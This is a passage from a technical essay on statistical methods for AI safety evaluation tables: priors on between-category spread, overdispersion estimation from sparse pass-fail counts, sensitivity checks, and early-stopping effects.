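Luettgau and colleagues use a half-normal prior with scale 0.1 for the spread between domains. A half-normal distribution is a normal distribution centred on zero with its negative half folded over, so this one puts 95% of its weight below 0.2. The spread is a standard deviation in log-odds, which is hard to judge directly. Around an overall failure rate of 16%, a spread of 0.1 implies that about 95% of categories have failure rates between 13% and 19%. Few people would expect a model to be that consistent across 20 hazards.

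The domain example conflicts with this prior. The estimated accuracies were 47% in coding and 84% in reasoning, a gap of 1.8 in log-odds. Under the prior, the chance of a gap that large is less than one in a million. The results were still sensible because the 1,257 coding responses and 6,768 reasoning responses easily outweighed the prior.

Five responses per category can't do the same. When the spread $\tau$ is small, the log-likelihood of the invented table increases by about

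$$\tfrac12\tau^2\Big[\sum_i (y_i-n\hat p)^2 - mn\hat p(1-\hat p)\Big] = \tfrac12\tau^2\,(33.2-13.4) = 9.9\,\tau^2,$$

while the logarithm of the prior density falls by $\tau^2/(2\times0.1^2) = 50\,\tau^2$. The posterior is therefore close to a half-normal with scale 0.11, almost the same as the prior. The estimate for the category that failed all five times would be about 17%, compared with 16.5% for a category that never failed.

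For the beta-binomial model of GAIA, Luettgau and colleagues put a Gamma(1, 0.1) prior on the concentration $\kappa$. This is an exponential distribution with mean 10. Since $\rho$ is above 0.4 when $\kappa$ is below 1.5, the prior probability of such strong overdispersion is

$$1-e^{-0.1\times1.5} = 0.14.$$

The prior median of $\rho$ is 0.13, and the middle 95% runs from 0.03 to 0.80. This prior is a much more reasonable starting point for hazard categories, although the paper uses it for repeated attempts at a task, not categories. So two priors from the same paper would lead to opposite conclusions about the invented table.

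Luettgau and colleagues recommend prior predictive checks, which would catch the problem. Before looking at the real table, the analyst simulates tables from the prior and checks whether they look plausible. With the half-normal prior of scale 0.1 and an average rate of 16%, only about one simulated table in 440 would contain a category with five failures out of five, compared with one in 480 when all categories share a common rate.

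### Priors that act as extra data

*Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton, 2024) also uses a beta-binomial hierarchy, with priors on $\alpha$ and $\beta$. These two parameters act like counts of earlier successes and failures.

A small simulated example shows how much these counts can contribute. Two models, A and B, answer questions on three tasks. B's true accuracy on the first task is 52.5%, compared with 50% for A, and the models are equally accurate on the other two.

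| Correct answers | Task 1 (200 questions) | Task 2 (10,000) | Task 3 (20,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Model B | 115 | 5,000 | 10,000 |

A bootstrap interval for the difference in average accuracy between models A and B includes zero. Longjohn and colleagues count this as a wrong conclusion, though it only leaves the question open. They then fit the hierarchical model with tight priors centred on $\alpha = \beta = 2000$ for A, and on $\alpha = 2100$ and $\beta = 1900$ for B. The new interval excludes zero, and they conclude that B is better.

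These priors are equivalent to about 4,000 earlier answers on every task, with 50% correct for A and 52.5% correct for B. On the first task they outweigh the 200 real answers by 20 to 1. They also favour B on the other two tasks, where the models are equally good. Repeating the calculation with different priors and the same answers gives:

| Priors | Estimated gap, A minus B | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
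| As in the paper, favouring B | −1.3 points | −2.1 to −0.3 |
| Both models centred on 50% | −0.1 points | −1.0 to 0.8 |
| Swapped, favouring A | 1.1 points | 0.2 to 1.9 |

The interval in the top row is the published one. With equal priors, the evidence that B is better disappears. With the priors swapped, the same method leads to the conclusion that A is better, even though B got 15 more questions right. About nine tenths of the published gap comes from the priors. The example shows that correct prior knowledge can help, but an evaluator who already knew that B was better would have little need for the test.

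For their real data, Longjohn and colleagues use exponential priors with mean 10,000 on both $\alpha$ and $\beta$. They chose these to allow a wide range of prior counts, and suggest a stricter prior for anyone who wants more shrinkage. These priors are extremely strong on the spread between categories, even though they look vague on the counts. The sum $\kappa = \alpha+\beta$ has a density proportional to $\kappa e^{-\kappa/10000}$, with a mean of 20,000 and a middle 95% from about 2,400 to 56,000, which corresponds to values of $\rho$ between 0.00002 and 0.0004.

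These priors would pool the categories in the invented table almost completely. Under them, the prior probability that $\rho$ exceeds 0.1 is about one in 2.5 million. The table is hundreds of times more probable at a $\rho$ of 0.35 than at 0, but updating on it raises the probability that $\rho$ exceeds 0.1 to only about one in 10,000. Every category would get an estimate of about 16.7%, and even the category with five failures would be only 0.04 percentage points above the average.

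Longjohn and colleagues set these priors for a much larger benchmark, the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark, which has 19 image-classification tasks with between 711 and 73,728 test images each. With that much data, even modest differences between tasks outweigh the prior. For the top model, the 83.4% interval for average accuracy was 67.7% to 68.2% with the Bayesian method and 67.8% to 68.1% with the bootstrap. The priors did no harm there, but using them as a default for a small safety evaluation would hide the worst category.

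### Weakly informative priors

Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, calls a prior weakly informative if it is proper (its total probability is 1) but deliberately contains less information than the analyst has. For hazard categories, such a prior might rule out absurd amounts of spread while allowing anything from near-equality to very large differences.

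Making the prior as vague as possible isn't a safe alternative. A prior that is flat in $\ln\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the spread, has infinite weight near zero. As $\sigma$ approaches zero, the likelihood approaches the value for a single common rate, which is positive, so the posterior has infinite weight there too. The inverse-gamma($\varepsilon$, $\varepsilon$) prior on the variance, once a popular default, has the same underlying problem. It is proper for any positive $\varepsilon$, but if the data are compatible with a small spread, the result depends on which tiny $\varepsilon$ the analyst picked.

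Gelman compares priors on the spread between schools, using the results of test-coaching programmes in eight schools. Under a uniform prior, the posterior supported values up to about 20 points on the test, with a tail above that. An inverse-gamma(1, 1) prior, though meant to be uninformative, gave a lower spread and much more shrinkage on the same data.

The uniform prior on $\sigma$ tends to overestimate the spread, and with only one or two groups it doesn't give a valid posterior. A model with two domains, like the one in HiBayES, therefore needs some prior information. Pass-fail counts can also cause a problem that doesn't arise in Gelman's normal model. If each category passes all its prompts or fails all of them, the likelihood doesn't fall to zero as the spread in log-odds grows, so a uniform prior that extends to infinity gives no valid posterior, however many categories there are.

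For small numbers of groups, Gelman recommends the half-$t$ family. Its best-known member is the half-Cauchy, with density proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1+(\sigma/A)^2}.$$

The scale $A$ sets where the density starts to fall. The tail falls slowly, so strong data can still pull the estimate to a large value. Polson and Scott (2012) argue in *On the Half-Cauchy Prior for a Global Scale Parameter* that the half-Cauchy should replace the inverse-gamma as the default when a proper prior is needed. In the simulations in *Selection of inverse gamma and half-t priors for hierarchical models* (2021), half-$t$ priors gave less biased estimates of the spread in most settings, but inverse-gamma priors generally gave shorter intervals with similar coverage.

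A heavy tail is also less attractive in log-odds than on many other scales. A half-Cauchy with $A = 1$ gives a 13% probability to spreads above 5, where most categories would almost always pass or almost always fail. In a later blog post, *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation*, Gelman (2018) says he has moved from the half-Cauchy and similar priors to a half-normal with scale 1. This prior puts 95% of its weight on spreads below about 2 in log-odds, roughly the estimate from the logistic-normal fit to the invented table. It would pull that estimate down somewhat but wouldn't erase the differences between categories.

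### Penalties that keep the spread above zero

Analysts who prefer maximum likelihood can avoid zero estimates by adding a penalty. Chung, Rabe-Hesketh and colleagues (2013), in *A Nondegenerate Penalized Likelihood Estimator for Variance Parameters in Multilevel Models*, recommend one that amounts to maximising

$$\ell(\sigma) + \ln\sigma,$$

where $\ell(\sigma)$ is the log-likelihood. Since $\ln\sigma$ goes to minus infinity at zero, the maximum can't be there. The result is the peak of a posterior distribution whose prior density is zero at $\sigma = 0$.

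The size of the correction follows from a short calculation. Suppose maximum likelihood gives zero and the log-likelihood falls away from there as $-\sigma^2/(2s^2)$, where $s$ acts as a standard error. The slope of the penalised function is

$$\frac{1}{\sigma} - \frac{\sigma}{s^2},$$

which is zero at $\sigma = s$. The estimate is therefore about one standard error above zero, a value that the data can't rule out. The likelihood becomes steeper as the number of groups grows, but the penalty stays the same, so the method approaches ordinary maximum likelihood in large samples.

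The six GPT-5.3 categories without specialized advice have 6 failures in 59 responses altogether, and maximum likelihood estimates zero spread between them. In a logistic-normal model, the log-likelihood falls by about $0.7\tau^2$ for $\tau$ near zero, so $s$ is about 0.85. With a spread of that size, most categories would have failure rates between about 2% and 31%. For six categories with about ten prompts each, that range is more believable than six identical rates of 10%.

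Chung and colleagues developed the method for linear models, and they report better estimates and standard errors than with ordinary or restricted maximum likelihood. They also find that their default estimate approximates the posterior median under a noninformative prior. But it is still a single estimate, so it has the same drawback as empirical Bayes.

### Learning the spread from earlier models

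Earlier evaluations are often the most defensible source for a prior. If an evaluator has tested ten previous models on the same 20 categories, those results show how much failure rates usually differ between categories. Luettgau and colleagues propose, but haven't built or tested, a system that stores the results of past evaluations and uses them as priors for new ones, either inside a company or openly.

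In *Shared and distinct exonic parts in alternative paths of splicing bubbles*, Witoslawski, Aquino and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to genomics. They run hundreds of thousands of beta-binomial tests for differences in how cells assemble RNA. Each test has too little data to estimate overdispersion reliably, so they move each estimate of $\ln\kappa$ towards the average over all tests. In simulated data, separate maximum likelihood estimates often reached the binomial limit of no overdispersion, which led to 1,508 false positives in genes with no true difference. Shrinkage reduced this to 899.

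The same calculation works for a new AI model. Let $z$ be the estimate of $\ln\kappa$ from the new table, with variance $v$. Let $z_0$ be the average over earlier models, and $v_0$ the variance of the true values between models. The combined estimate is

$$\tilde z = \frac{z/v + z_0/v_0}{1/v+1/v_0}.$$

For the invented table, $\kappa$ is 1.82, so $z = 0.60$, with a standard error of about 0.70. Suppose $\kappa$ was typically 4 for earlier models (a $\rho$ of 0.20), and $\ln\kappa$ had a standard deviation of 0.5 across them. Then $\tilde z$ is 1.12, which corresponds to a $\rho$ of 0.25. The 95% interval for $\rho$ narrows from 0.11–0.67 to 0.13–0.42. The estimate for the category with five failures would be about 68%.

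Part of the variation in the earlier estimates is sampling noise, and including it in $v_0$ gives the earlier models too little weight. Also, if an earlier table has an estimated $\rho$ of 0, its $\ln\kappa$ is infinite and can't go into an average. Fitting one hierarchical model to all the tables at once solves both problems.

A more serious concern is that the new model may differ from the earlier ones. Safety training could bring the failure rates for most hazards close to zero and leave one unchanged, which would increase the spread just when earlier models suggest it should be small. The prior would then pull the estimate for the bad category towards the others. Genomics has hundreds of thousands of tests from which to learn how much dispersion varies, but an evaluator with a few earlier models will know $v_0$ only roughly. A wide prior is therefore safer. It is also safer to fix the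 list of earlier models before seeing the new results, so that a developer can't pick the ones that make the new model look better.

### Running a sensitivity check

A sensitivity check repeats the analysis of the same data under several priors and compares the conclusions. Gelman's three analyses of the eight schools are a simple example. At least one prior should be acceptable to a sceptical reader. The analyst should translate each prior into category rates or values of $\rho$ before fitting. The comparison should cover the results that affect a decision as well as the spread.

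Here are approximate results for the invented table. Every row uses a uniform prior on the overall rate. For the row with scale 1, the calculation converts the spread in log-odds to $\rho$ and uses the beta-binomial likelihood.

| Prior on the spread | Prior median of $\rho$ | Posterior median of $\rho$ (95% interval) | Estimate after 0 of 5 | Estimate after 5 of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on $\rho$ | 0.50 | 0.39 (0.14–0.68) | 5% | 79% |
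| Gamma(1, 0.1) on $\kappa$ | 0.13 | 0.28 (0.08–0.60) | 6% | 70% |
| Half-normal, scale 1, in log-odds | 0.06 | 0.26 (0.07–0.46) | 6% | 68% |
| Half-normal, scale 0.1, in log-odds | 0.0006 | 0.0008 (below 0.01) | 16.5% | 17% |
| Exponential, mean 10,000, on $\alpha$ and $\beta$ | 0.00006 | 0.00006 (below 0.001) | 17% | 17% |

The priors in the two bottom rows are unreasonable for this table because they rule out substantial overdispersion. In both rows, the posterior median is nearly the same as the prior median, even though the table contains strong evidence against a common rate. Comparing the prior and posterior medians is a quick way to find a prior that largely determines the posterior.

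The conclusion about the worst category is fairly stable under the other three priors, which all put its estimate between 68% and 79%, far above the overall rate. For the clean categories, the small differences could matter. If the acceptable failure rate is 5%, the estimate is just under the limit with the uniform prior (4.6%) and just over it with the other two. An evaluator shouldn't clear those categories based on the choice of prior. The overall failure rate is less sensitive to the prior, with 95% intervals of roughly 9% to 33% under the uniform prior and 9% to 30% under the gamma prior. The two most restrictive priors narrow this to about 10% to 24%, which overstates the precision of the estimate.

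The check in the table varies only the prior on the spread. All five analyses treat the categories as draws from one smooth distribution, and a mixture prior that allows for a few unusual categories could give a different estimate for the category with five failures. Gelman regards any weakly informative prior as provisional. If the posterior looks unreasonable, the analyst has knowledge that the prior left out and should revise the prior. In a safety evaluation, the report should show results from both priors, since changing a prior after seeing the results is also an easy way to make a failing category look better.

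## Whether sparse counts can fix the amount of overdispersion

The prior on the spread matters so much because the counts provide so little information about $\rho$. More categories would reduce part of the uncertainty about $\rho$, but the rest would remain even with a million categories if each had only five responses.

### What five responses per category can reveal

With one response per category, the counts depend only on the average failure rate. If 16 of 100 categories fail, every category might fail 16% of the time ($\rho = 0$), or 16 of them might always fail and the others never ($\rho = 1$).

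More responses reveal more, and the limit follows from a short argument. In a category with failure rate $p$, any $k$ chosen responses all fail with probability $p^k$. A category with $y$ failures in $n$ responses contains $\binom{n}{k}$ groups of $k$ responses, and in $\binom{y}{k}$ of them every response failed. Averaging over categories gives

$$\mathrm{E}\left[\binom{Y}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right] = \mathrm{E}[p^k], \qquad k = 1,\dots,n.$$

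Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Populations of Parameters*, use this average to estimate the moments of the rates, meaning the averages of $p$, $p^2$, $p^3$ and so on. The invented table has 15 pairs of failures within categories out of 200 possible pairs, so the estimate of the second moment is 0.075. Subtracting the square of the mean leaves a variance of 0.049, or a $\rho$ of 0.37. (Dividing by 20 instead of 19 accounts for the difference from 0.40.)

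The formula stops at $k = n$ because five responses contain no group of six. A cleverer method couldn't get further. The probability of a count is

$$P(Y=y) = \binom{n}{y}\,\mathrm{E}\big[p^y(1-p)^{n-y}\big],$$

and multiplying out the bracket gives no power of $p$ above $p^n$. The first $n$ moments therefore determine the probability of every possible table. If two distributions of category rates share their first five moments, five responses per category can never tell them apart.

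Since $\rho$ depends only on the first two moments, two responses per category are enough in principle to estimate it. Tian and colleagues give the example of many coins, each flipped twice. If about a quarter of the coins land heads twice, a quarter land tails twice and half land once each way, nearly all must be close to fair, because differences between the coins would produce more matching pairs.

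Claims about very safe or very dangerous categories are another matter. The beta distribution fitted to the invented table by maximum likelihood has $\alpha = 0.30$ and $\beta = 1.52$. A standard technique for numerical integration, Gaussian quadrature, produces distributions with only a few distinct rates that have the same first five moments. Here are two of them, with the original:

| Distribution of category rates | Share failing under 1% of the time | Share failing over half the time | Chance of 100 passes in a row |
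|---|---|---|---|
| The fitted beta | 29% | 11% | 26% |
| 68% of categories at 2.9%, 26% at 36%, 7% at 80% | 0% | 7% | 3% |
| 42% of categories at 0%, 37% at 13%, 17% at 48%, 4% at 84% | 42% | 4% | 42% |

All three distributions give exactly the same probability to every count from 0 to 5. But in one of them every category has a failure rate of at least 2.9%, and in another 42% of categories never fail. The numbers in the last three columns therefore come from the assumed shape of the distribution.

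Tian and colleagues turn this into a general limit. They measure error by the earth mover's distance, which is the average gap between the true and estimated rates after sorting both from lowest to highest. For any method, there is a distribution of rates on which the expected error exceeds $1/(4n)$, however many categories there are. With five responses per category, the bound is five percentage points, which is as large as many acceptable failure rates.

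Their own method does well when there are very many groups, but hazard categories usually number in the tens. They tried it on 25,156 airline flights with at least 50 records each. Using only six or ten records per flight, they recovered the distribution of delay probabilities very closely.

### Fitting without an assumed shape

An analyst can also use maximum likelihood to estimate the distribution of rates without assuming its shape. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* (Vinayak, Kong and colleagues, 2019) proves that the error of this estimate is within a constant factor of the smallest possible when groups far outnumber the responses in each. If $n$, the number of responses per group, is small compared with the logarithm of the number of groups, the error shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, rather than the $1/\sqrt{n}$ of raw proportions. Matching the moments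 works equally well in that range, but fails with larger $n$ because the high moments are too noisy.

The invented table illustrates the noise. The category with five failures supplies 10 of the 15 pairs used to estimate the second moment, 10 of the 11 triples used for the third, and all the sets of four and five used for the fourth and fifth.

Vinayak and colleagues also note that very often no distribution of rates matches the observed counts exactly. The invented table, for example, has no category with four failures. The expected share of fours is zero only if every category always fails or never fails, but then there would be no ones, twos or threes either. Maximum likelihood picks the closest set of count probabilities that some distribution can produce. That set is unique, although many distributions may produce it.

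For the invented table, a distribution with three rates fits slightly better than the beta, with a log-likelihood of −23.4 compared with −24.3. In this distribution, 47% of categories never fail, 48% fail 23% of the time and 5% always fail. It gives an estimate of over 99% for the category with five failures, while the beta gives 78%. For a category with no failures, it gives 5% and the beta gives 4%. Dropping the beta assumption therefore doesn't make the analysis neutral, because a single category can then get a fitted rate of its own.

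### The influence of one category

Suppose the category that failed five times had failed only once, and nothing else changed. The table would then have 12 failures, and the estimates would become:

| | Original table | With 1 failure instead of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Moment estimate of $\rho$ | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| Maximum likelihood estimate of $\rho$ | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Weight on a category's own data (moment fit) | 0.77 | 0.40 |
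| Estimate after 0 of 5 (moment fit) | 4% | 7% |
| Estimate after 3 of 5 (moment fit) | 50% | 31% |

In the fourth row, one category has improved and the overall rate has fallen from 16% to 12%, yet the estimate for each of the 12 clean categories has almost doubled. This happens because the categories now look more alike, so the estimate for each clean category moves further towards the average. The result follows correctly from the model, but a developer who fixed one hazard would struggle to explain why 12 others now look worse.

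Maximum likelihood is barely more robust than moments here, since both estimates fall by more than two thirds.

A jackknife gives a rough error bar for $\rho$ that includes this sensitivity. The analyst leaves out each category in turn, recomputes the moment estimate, and combines the differences. Leaving out the category with five failures gives 0.15, while leaving out any of the other 19 gives a value between 0.40 and 0.45. The standard error is 0.27, and the category with five failures accounts for more than four fifths of the jackknife variance. The jackknife isn't reliable when one observation dominates like this, so the 0.27 suggests that the estimate is uncertain but doesn't reliably measure by how much.

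### Zero and negative estimates

Now take a table in which 12 of the 20 categories have one failure each and the other eight have none. The overall rate is again 12%. The sample variance of the counts is 0.25 and the binomial variance is 0.53, so $\hat\phi = 0.48$ and

$$\hat\rho = \frac{0.48-1}{4} = -0.13.$$

The lowest possible value is $-1/(n-1)$, or −0.25 with five responses per category, which occurs when all categories have the same count (other than zero or five). A negative value might mean that someone has balanced the prompts within each category, but more often it is due to chance.

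Because the variance of category rates can't be negative, software usually reports zero. The category estimates then shrink completely, as they do for the six GPT-5.3 categories. All 20 categories get an estimate of 12%, even though the table is compatible with moderate differences between them.

Wang, Yandell and Rutledge (1992), in *The dilemma of negative analysis of variance estimators of intraclass correlation*, studied what happens when researchers replace negative estimates of $\rho$ with zero or leave them out. They worked in animal genetics, where $\rho$ measures how much relatives resemble each other. They computed the exact bias and error of five estimators for equal-sized families and normally distributed data, in designs with 50, 100 and 200 animals. One of their examples has the same layout as the invented table, with 20 families of five and a true $\rho$ of 0.10. About one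 estimate in seven would be negative in that design, based on the distribution they use.

Replacing negative values with zero always reduced the mean squared error, so it is a sensible choice for a single table, but it also biases the estimate upward. For true values below 0.10, the bias from either practice could range from 15% to 1,000% of the true $\rho$, while the unaltered analysis-of-variance estimate was usually off by less than 10%.

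This matters for evaluators who use earlier models to learn how much categories usually differ. Suppose $\rho$ is zero for every model, and each model has a table of 20 categories with five responses each. With normally distributed data, the average estimate would be about 0.03 if the evaluator set negative values to zero, and about 0.06 if they dropped those tables. Negative estimates should therefore stay in any average. For a single table, *How to estimate the intra-cluster correlation coefficient strictly positively?* (Gabler and Ganninger, 2012) proposes an adjusted likelihood that avoids zero and negative estimates, similar in purpose to the penalty that keeps the spread above zero.

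A small positive estimate can also be hard to tell from zero. Tian and colleagues examined whether the chance of a puppy being male differs between Norwegian dog litters. They started from about 8,000 litters and used those with at least ten puppies. They conclude that the data are indistinguishable from an even chance in every litter. But their first two moments, 0.497 and 0.249 after rounding, imply a standard deviation between litters of about 3 to 5.5 percentage points. The upper end is about the same as the spread Hjort found between Saxon families, so although the dog data may well be compatible with no variation, they don't rule out a spread that large.

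### Precision and the division of responses

For $m$ categories with $n$ responses each, the variance of the estimated $\rho$ is approximately

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\rho) \approx \frac{2(1-\rho)^2\big[1+(n-1)\rho\big]^2}{n(n-1)(m-1)}.$$

Wang and colleagues trace the large-sample formula for families of equal size to R. A. Fisher's work in 1925. The formula assumes normal data, so it is optimistic for pass-fail counts, but it is useful for comparing designs. The table below shows four ways to divide 100 responses. The last column assumes an average failure rate of 16%.

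| Categories × responses | Standard error of $\hat\rho$ if $\rho = 0.1$ | Standard error of $\hat\rho$ if $\rho = 0.3$ | Standard error of the overall rate if $\rho = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 × 2 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 4.2 points |
| 20 × 5 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| 10 × 10 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 7.1 points |
| 5 × 20 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 9.5 points |

Having only two responses per category leaves few pairs to compare, while having 20 gives many pairs, but from only five categories. If there are many categories, the best number of responses per category, $n$, for a fixed total is roughly $1 + 1/\rho$, which is about four at a $\rho$ of 0.3 and 11 at 0.1.

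The invented table's design is therefore close to the best one for estimating $\rho$ with 100 responses, but the standard error is still 0.11. A true value of 0.3 could easily produce an estimate anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 with five responses per category would take about 96 categories, or 480 responses.

Evaluators often can't add categories, because the list of hazards is fixed. With 20 categories and a $\rho$ of 0.3, raising the number of responses from five to 50 per category lowers the standard error from 0.11 to 0.07. No further increase can bring it below 0.068, because 20 rates are a small sample for estimating a spread, even when each rate is known well. The 50 responses would still be worthwhile, since each category's rate could then be estimated mostly from its own data.

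A different design, with many categories and few responses in each, is better for estimating the overall rate. When categories are equal in size, the standard error of the overall rate can be calculated without estimating $\rho$, so a weak estimate of $\rho$ mainly harms the shrunken category estimates and the weights for categories of unequal size.

For the invented table, the formula gives a standard error of 0.11 at the moment estimate of 0.40. The curvature of the beta-binomial likelihood gives 0.16, and the jackknife gives 0.27. The formula gives the smallest standard error because it treats counts of 0, 0, 0, 1 and 5 as normally distributed.

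### Why rare failures make matters worse

Information about $\rho$ comes from how failures cluster, so a table with few failures has little of it, however many responses it contains. Suppose only five of the 100 responses had failed. Five failures can fall into categories in seven patterns, and the moment estimate has one value for each:

| Failures in the affected categories | Moment estimate of $\rho$ |
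|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | −0.04 |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 0.07 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 0.18 |
| 3, 1, 1 | 0.29 |
| 3, 2 | 0.40 |
| 4, 1 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 1.07 |

The estimate of 1.07 is impossible because a correlation cannot exceed 1. The analysis-of-variance version gives exactly 1. Moving one failure to another category, or a single wrong grade, can change the conclusion from mild to strong overdispersion.

The beta-binomial model shows how often this leads to false pooling. With an average failure rate of 5% and a true $\rho$ of 0.3, about 27% of tables with 20 categories of five results each would give a moment estimate of zero or less, or have no failures and so give no estimate. With normal data, the figure would be about 0.3%. If the true $\rho$ is 0.1, the figures are about 40% for beta-binomial data and 14% for normal data. In most of the beta-binomial tables without a positive estimate, no category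 has more than one failure.

Those tables can include dangerous categories. A category that fails 40% of the time has a 34% chance of showing at most one failure in five responses. If the rest of the table looks just as uniform, empirical Bayes with an estimated $\rho$ of zero would assign that category the overall rate of a few percent.

A model with better safety training fails less often, so its own results provide less information about how uneven the remaining failures are. Collecting more responses helps mainly by producing more failures. If an evaluator can't collect more responses, the information about unevenness has to come from a prior.

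### Comparisons of estimators

Statisticians have proposed dozens of estimators of intraclass correlation for pass-fail data. *Estimating intraclass correlation for binary data* (Ridout, 1999) reviews many of them and compares them in an extensive simulation, which identified several useful estimators rather than a single best one. *Estimating intraclass correlation for binary data using extended quasi-likelihood* (Lee, 2004) reports that extended quasi-likelihood, a general-purpose method, can be inefficient when responses are correlated, and proposes a version that avoids the problem.

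In the simulations in *Beta‐binomial model for meta‐analysis of odds ratios*, an estimator based on a gamma approximation was best for small studies, and one based on the Breslow-Day test was best for studies with 100 or more patients. Restricted maximum likelihood, a popular default for normal data, was generally worse than the alternatives. The paper also explains why the usual chi-squared reference for testing differences between studies works badly when event rates are far from one half. That warning also applies to a table of failure counts, but the estimators don't carry over directly because they compare a treatment group with a control group in every study.

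Fletcher (2012), in *Estimating overdispersion when fitting a generalized linear model to sparse data*, proposes a replacement for Pearson's estimate of $\phi$ that has a smaller variance under a condition on the skewness of the counts. In a later message to the developers of the statistical language R, Fletcher, in *Estimating overdispersion when using glm for count and binomial data*, describes it as a small change to the code that should always improve on the existing estimate. It divides Pearson's estimate by

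$$1 + \frac{1}{m}\sum_i \frac{V'(\hat\mu_i)}{V(\hat\mu_i)}\,(y_i-\hat\mu_i),$$

where $\hat\mu_i$ is the expected count, $V$ is the binomial variance as a function of it, and $V'$ is the slope of $V$. With equal categories and one overall rate, the fraction $V'/V$ is the same for every category and the differences $y_i - \hat\mu_i$ add up to zero. The correction therefore leaves the invented table's 2.60 unchanged. It can help when categories differ in size or when the model includes features of the prompts.

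Intervals for $\rho$ have the same difficulty as the estimates. Shan (2021), in *Conservative confidence intervals for the intraclass correlation coefficient for clustered binary data*, notes that large-sample intervals often have unsatisfactory coverage when the sample is small or medium, or when $\rho$ or the response rate is near the edge of its range. A sparse safety table usually meets both conditions. Shan instead finds the limits by simulation.

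The choice of estimator seems to matter less than these comparisons might suggest. For the invented table, the moment, analysis-of-variance and likelihood estimates are 0.40, 0.38 and 0.35, but changing one category moved two of them below 0.13. For categories of equal size, the analysis-of-variance estimate is a reasonable default because it can't exceed 1 and has little bias in Wang and colleagues' calculations, except with two responses per group. Those calculations used normally distributed data, though, not pass-fail counts.

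*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026), a recent paper from the UK AI Security Institute, compared Bayesian versions of the beta-binomial and logistic-normal models on simulated AI benchmarks. Each benchmark had 20, 50 or 100 items with ten responses per item. The items' success rates came from a beta distribution with a concentration of 10, so $\rho$ was 0.09. Pilditch ran 25 simulations for each benchmark size at each of nine average success rates, or 675 in total. For average rates from 0.1 to 0.9, the 94% intervals contained the true average only about 80% of the time with either model.

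Pilditch attributes the shortfall to finite-sample calibration and to the indirect way the model targets the population mean. Almost all of it seems to come from the target. The interval describes the average rate of the items in the benchmark, but the simulation checks it against the average of the population that supplied them. With $n$ responses to each of $m$ items, the variances for these two targets are approximately

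$$\frac{\mu(1-\mu)(1-\rho)}{nm} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\mu(1-\mu)\big(1+(n-1)\rho\big)}{nm}.$$

With ten responses and a concentration of 10, the first is exactly half of the second. An interval that is too narrow by a factor of $\sqrt2$ has 82% coverage instead of 94%, close to what Pilditch found. The same calculation predicts an average width of 0.071, and the simulation gave 0.070. The result is therefore not good evidence that either model estimates $\rho$ badly.

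The computing problems are more informative about $\rho$. The posterior sampler gave at least 120 times as many warnings of unreliable sampling with the beta-binomial as with the logistic-normal model, and in the worst case its thousands of draws were equivalent to about seven independent ones. Pilditch attributes this to the concentration parameter $\kappa$, on which sparse data place no clear upper limit. In benchmarks where every response passes, a success rate of 100% fits perfectly whatever $\kappa$ is.

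### Sample sizes that depend on earlier results

So far, the number of responses in each category has been fixed in advance. Pilditch's paper introduces optstop, a tool that continues testing during an evaluation where the estimate is uncertain and stops where it is precise enough. Sample sizes then depend on the results, and likelihood and moment methods no longer behave alike.

Suppose a category's responses are independent given its failure rate $p$, and the decision to continue sampling uses only results already recorded. Under any such stopping rule, a particular sequence with $y$ failures in $n$ responses has probability $p^y(1-p)^{n-y}$. Averaging this over the beta distribution of $p$ gives the beta-binomial probability without the factor $\binom{n}{y}$. That factor doesn't involve $\alpha$ or $\beta$, so the maximum likelihood estimate needs no correction for the stopping rule. A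 Bayesian posterior with a fixed prior doesn't need one either, a fact that Pilditch calls the Stopping Rule Principle.

Moment methods assume that a category with $n$ responses has $np$ failures on average, and a stopping rule can break this. Suppose an evaluator tests each category until its first failure, or stops after five passes. Let every category have the same failure rate of 16%, so the true $\rho$ is zero. Then 16% of categories fail on the first prompt and enter the table as one failure in one response, an observed rate of 100%. With a very large number of categories, the methods give:

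| Method | Overall failure rate | $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood, beta-binomial | 16% | 0 |
| Williams's weights | 21% | 0.25 |
| Unweighted average of the proportions | 30% | – |

Williams's method estimates substantial overdispersion where there is none, and its weights then raise the overall rate by giving too much influence to the categories that stopped early. Dividing total failures by total responses still gives 16%, but Pearson's dispersion factor is 1.57 instead of 1. More data wouldn't remove these errors.

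The protection for likelihood methods fails if the evaluator stops for reasons that the data don't record, such as an informal trial that looked alarming, or if the prior depends on the results. Pilditch acknowledges that optstop uses such a prior for single items, centring it on the item's observed success rate, but argues that the prior's influence fades before it can matter. The models that combine items use fixed priors. Even when the protection holds, it doesn't guarantee that a 95% interval captures the true value in 95% of repeated evaluations.

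Pilditch tested the tool on nine evaluations of about 200 items with ten planned responses each. It would have removed between 57% and 97% of the responses, and the average scores changed by only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. Pilditch compared average scores and rankings, which can stay accurate under early stopping even if the estimated spread between items doesn't.

Safety evaluators also need to check which outcome optstop counts as a success. When the estimated success rate falls below 1%, optstop requires an interval five times narrower before it stops, to avoid missing a rare success. It has no similar rule near 100%, so if passes count as successes, a category with very rare failures gets no extra testing. Scoring failures as 1 and passes as 0 applies the stricter rule to those categories.

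## Whether the categories are exchangeable

Pooling and shrinkage both treat the categories as draws from one population. The usual justification is that the categories are exchangeable, meaning that swapping their labels before seeing the data wouldn't change what we expect. Formally, the joint prior distribution of the rates $p_1,\dots,p_m$ stays the same under any reordering.

### What exchangeability means

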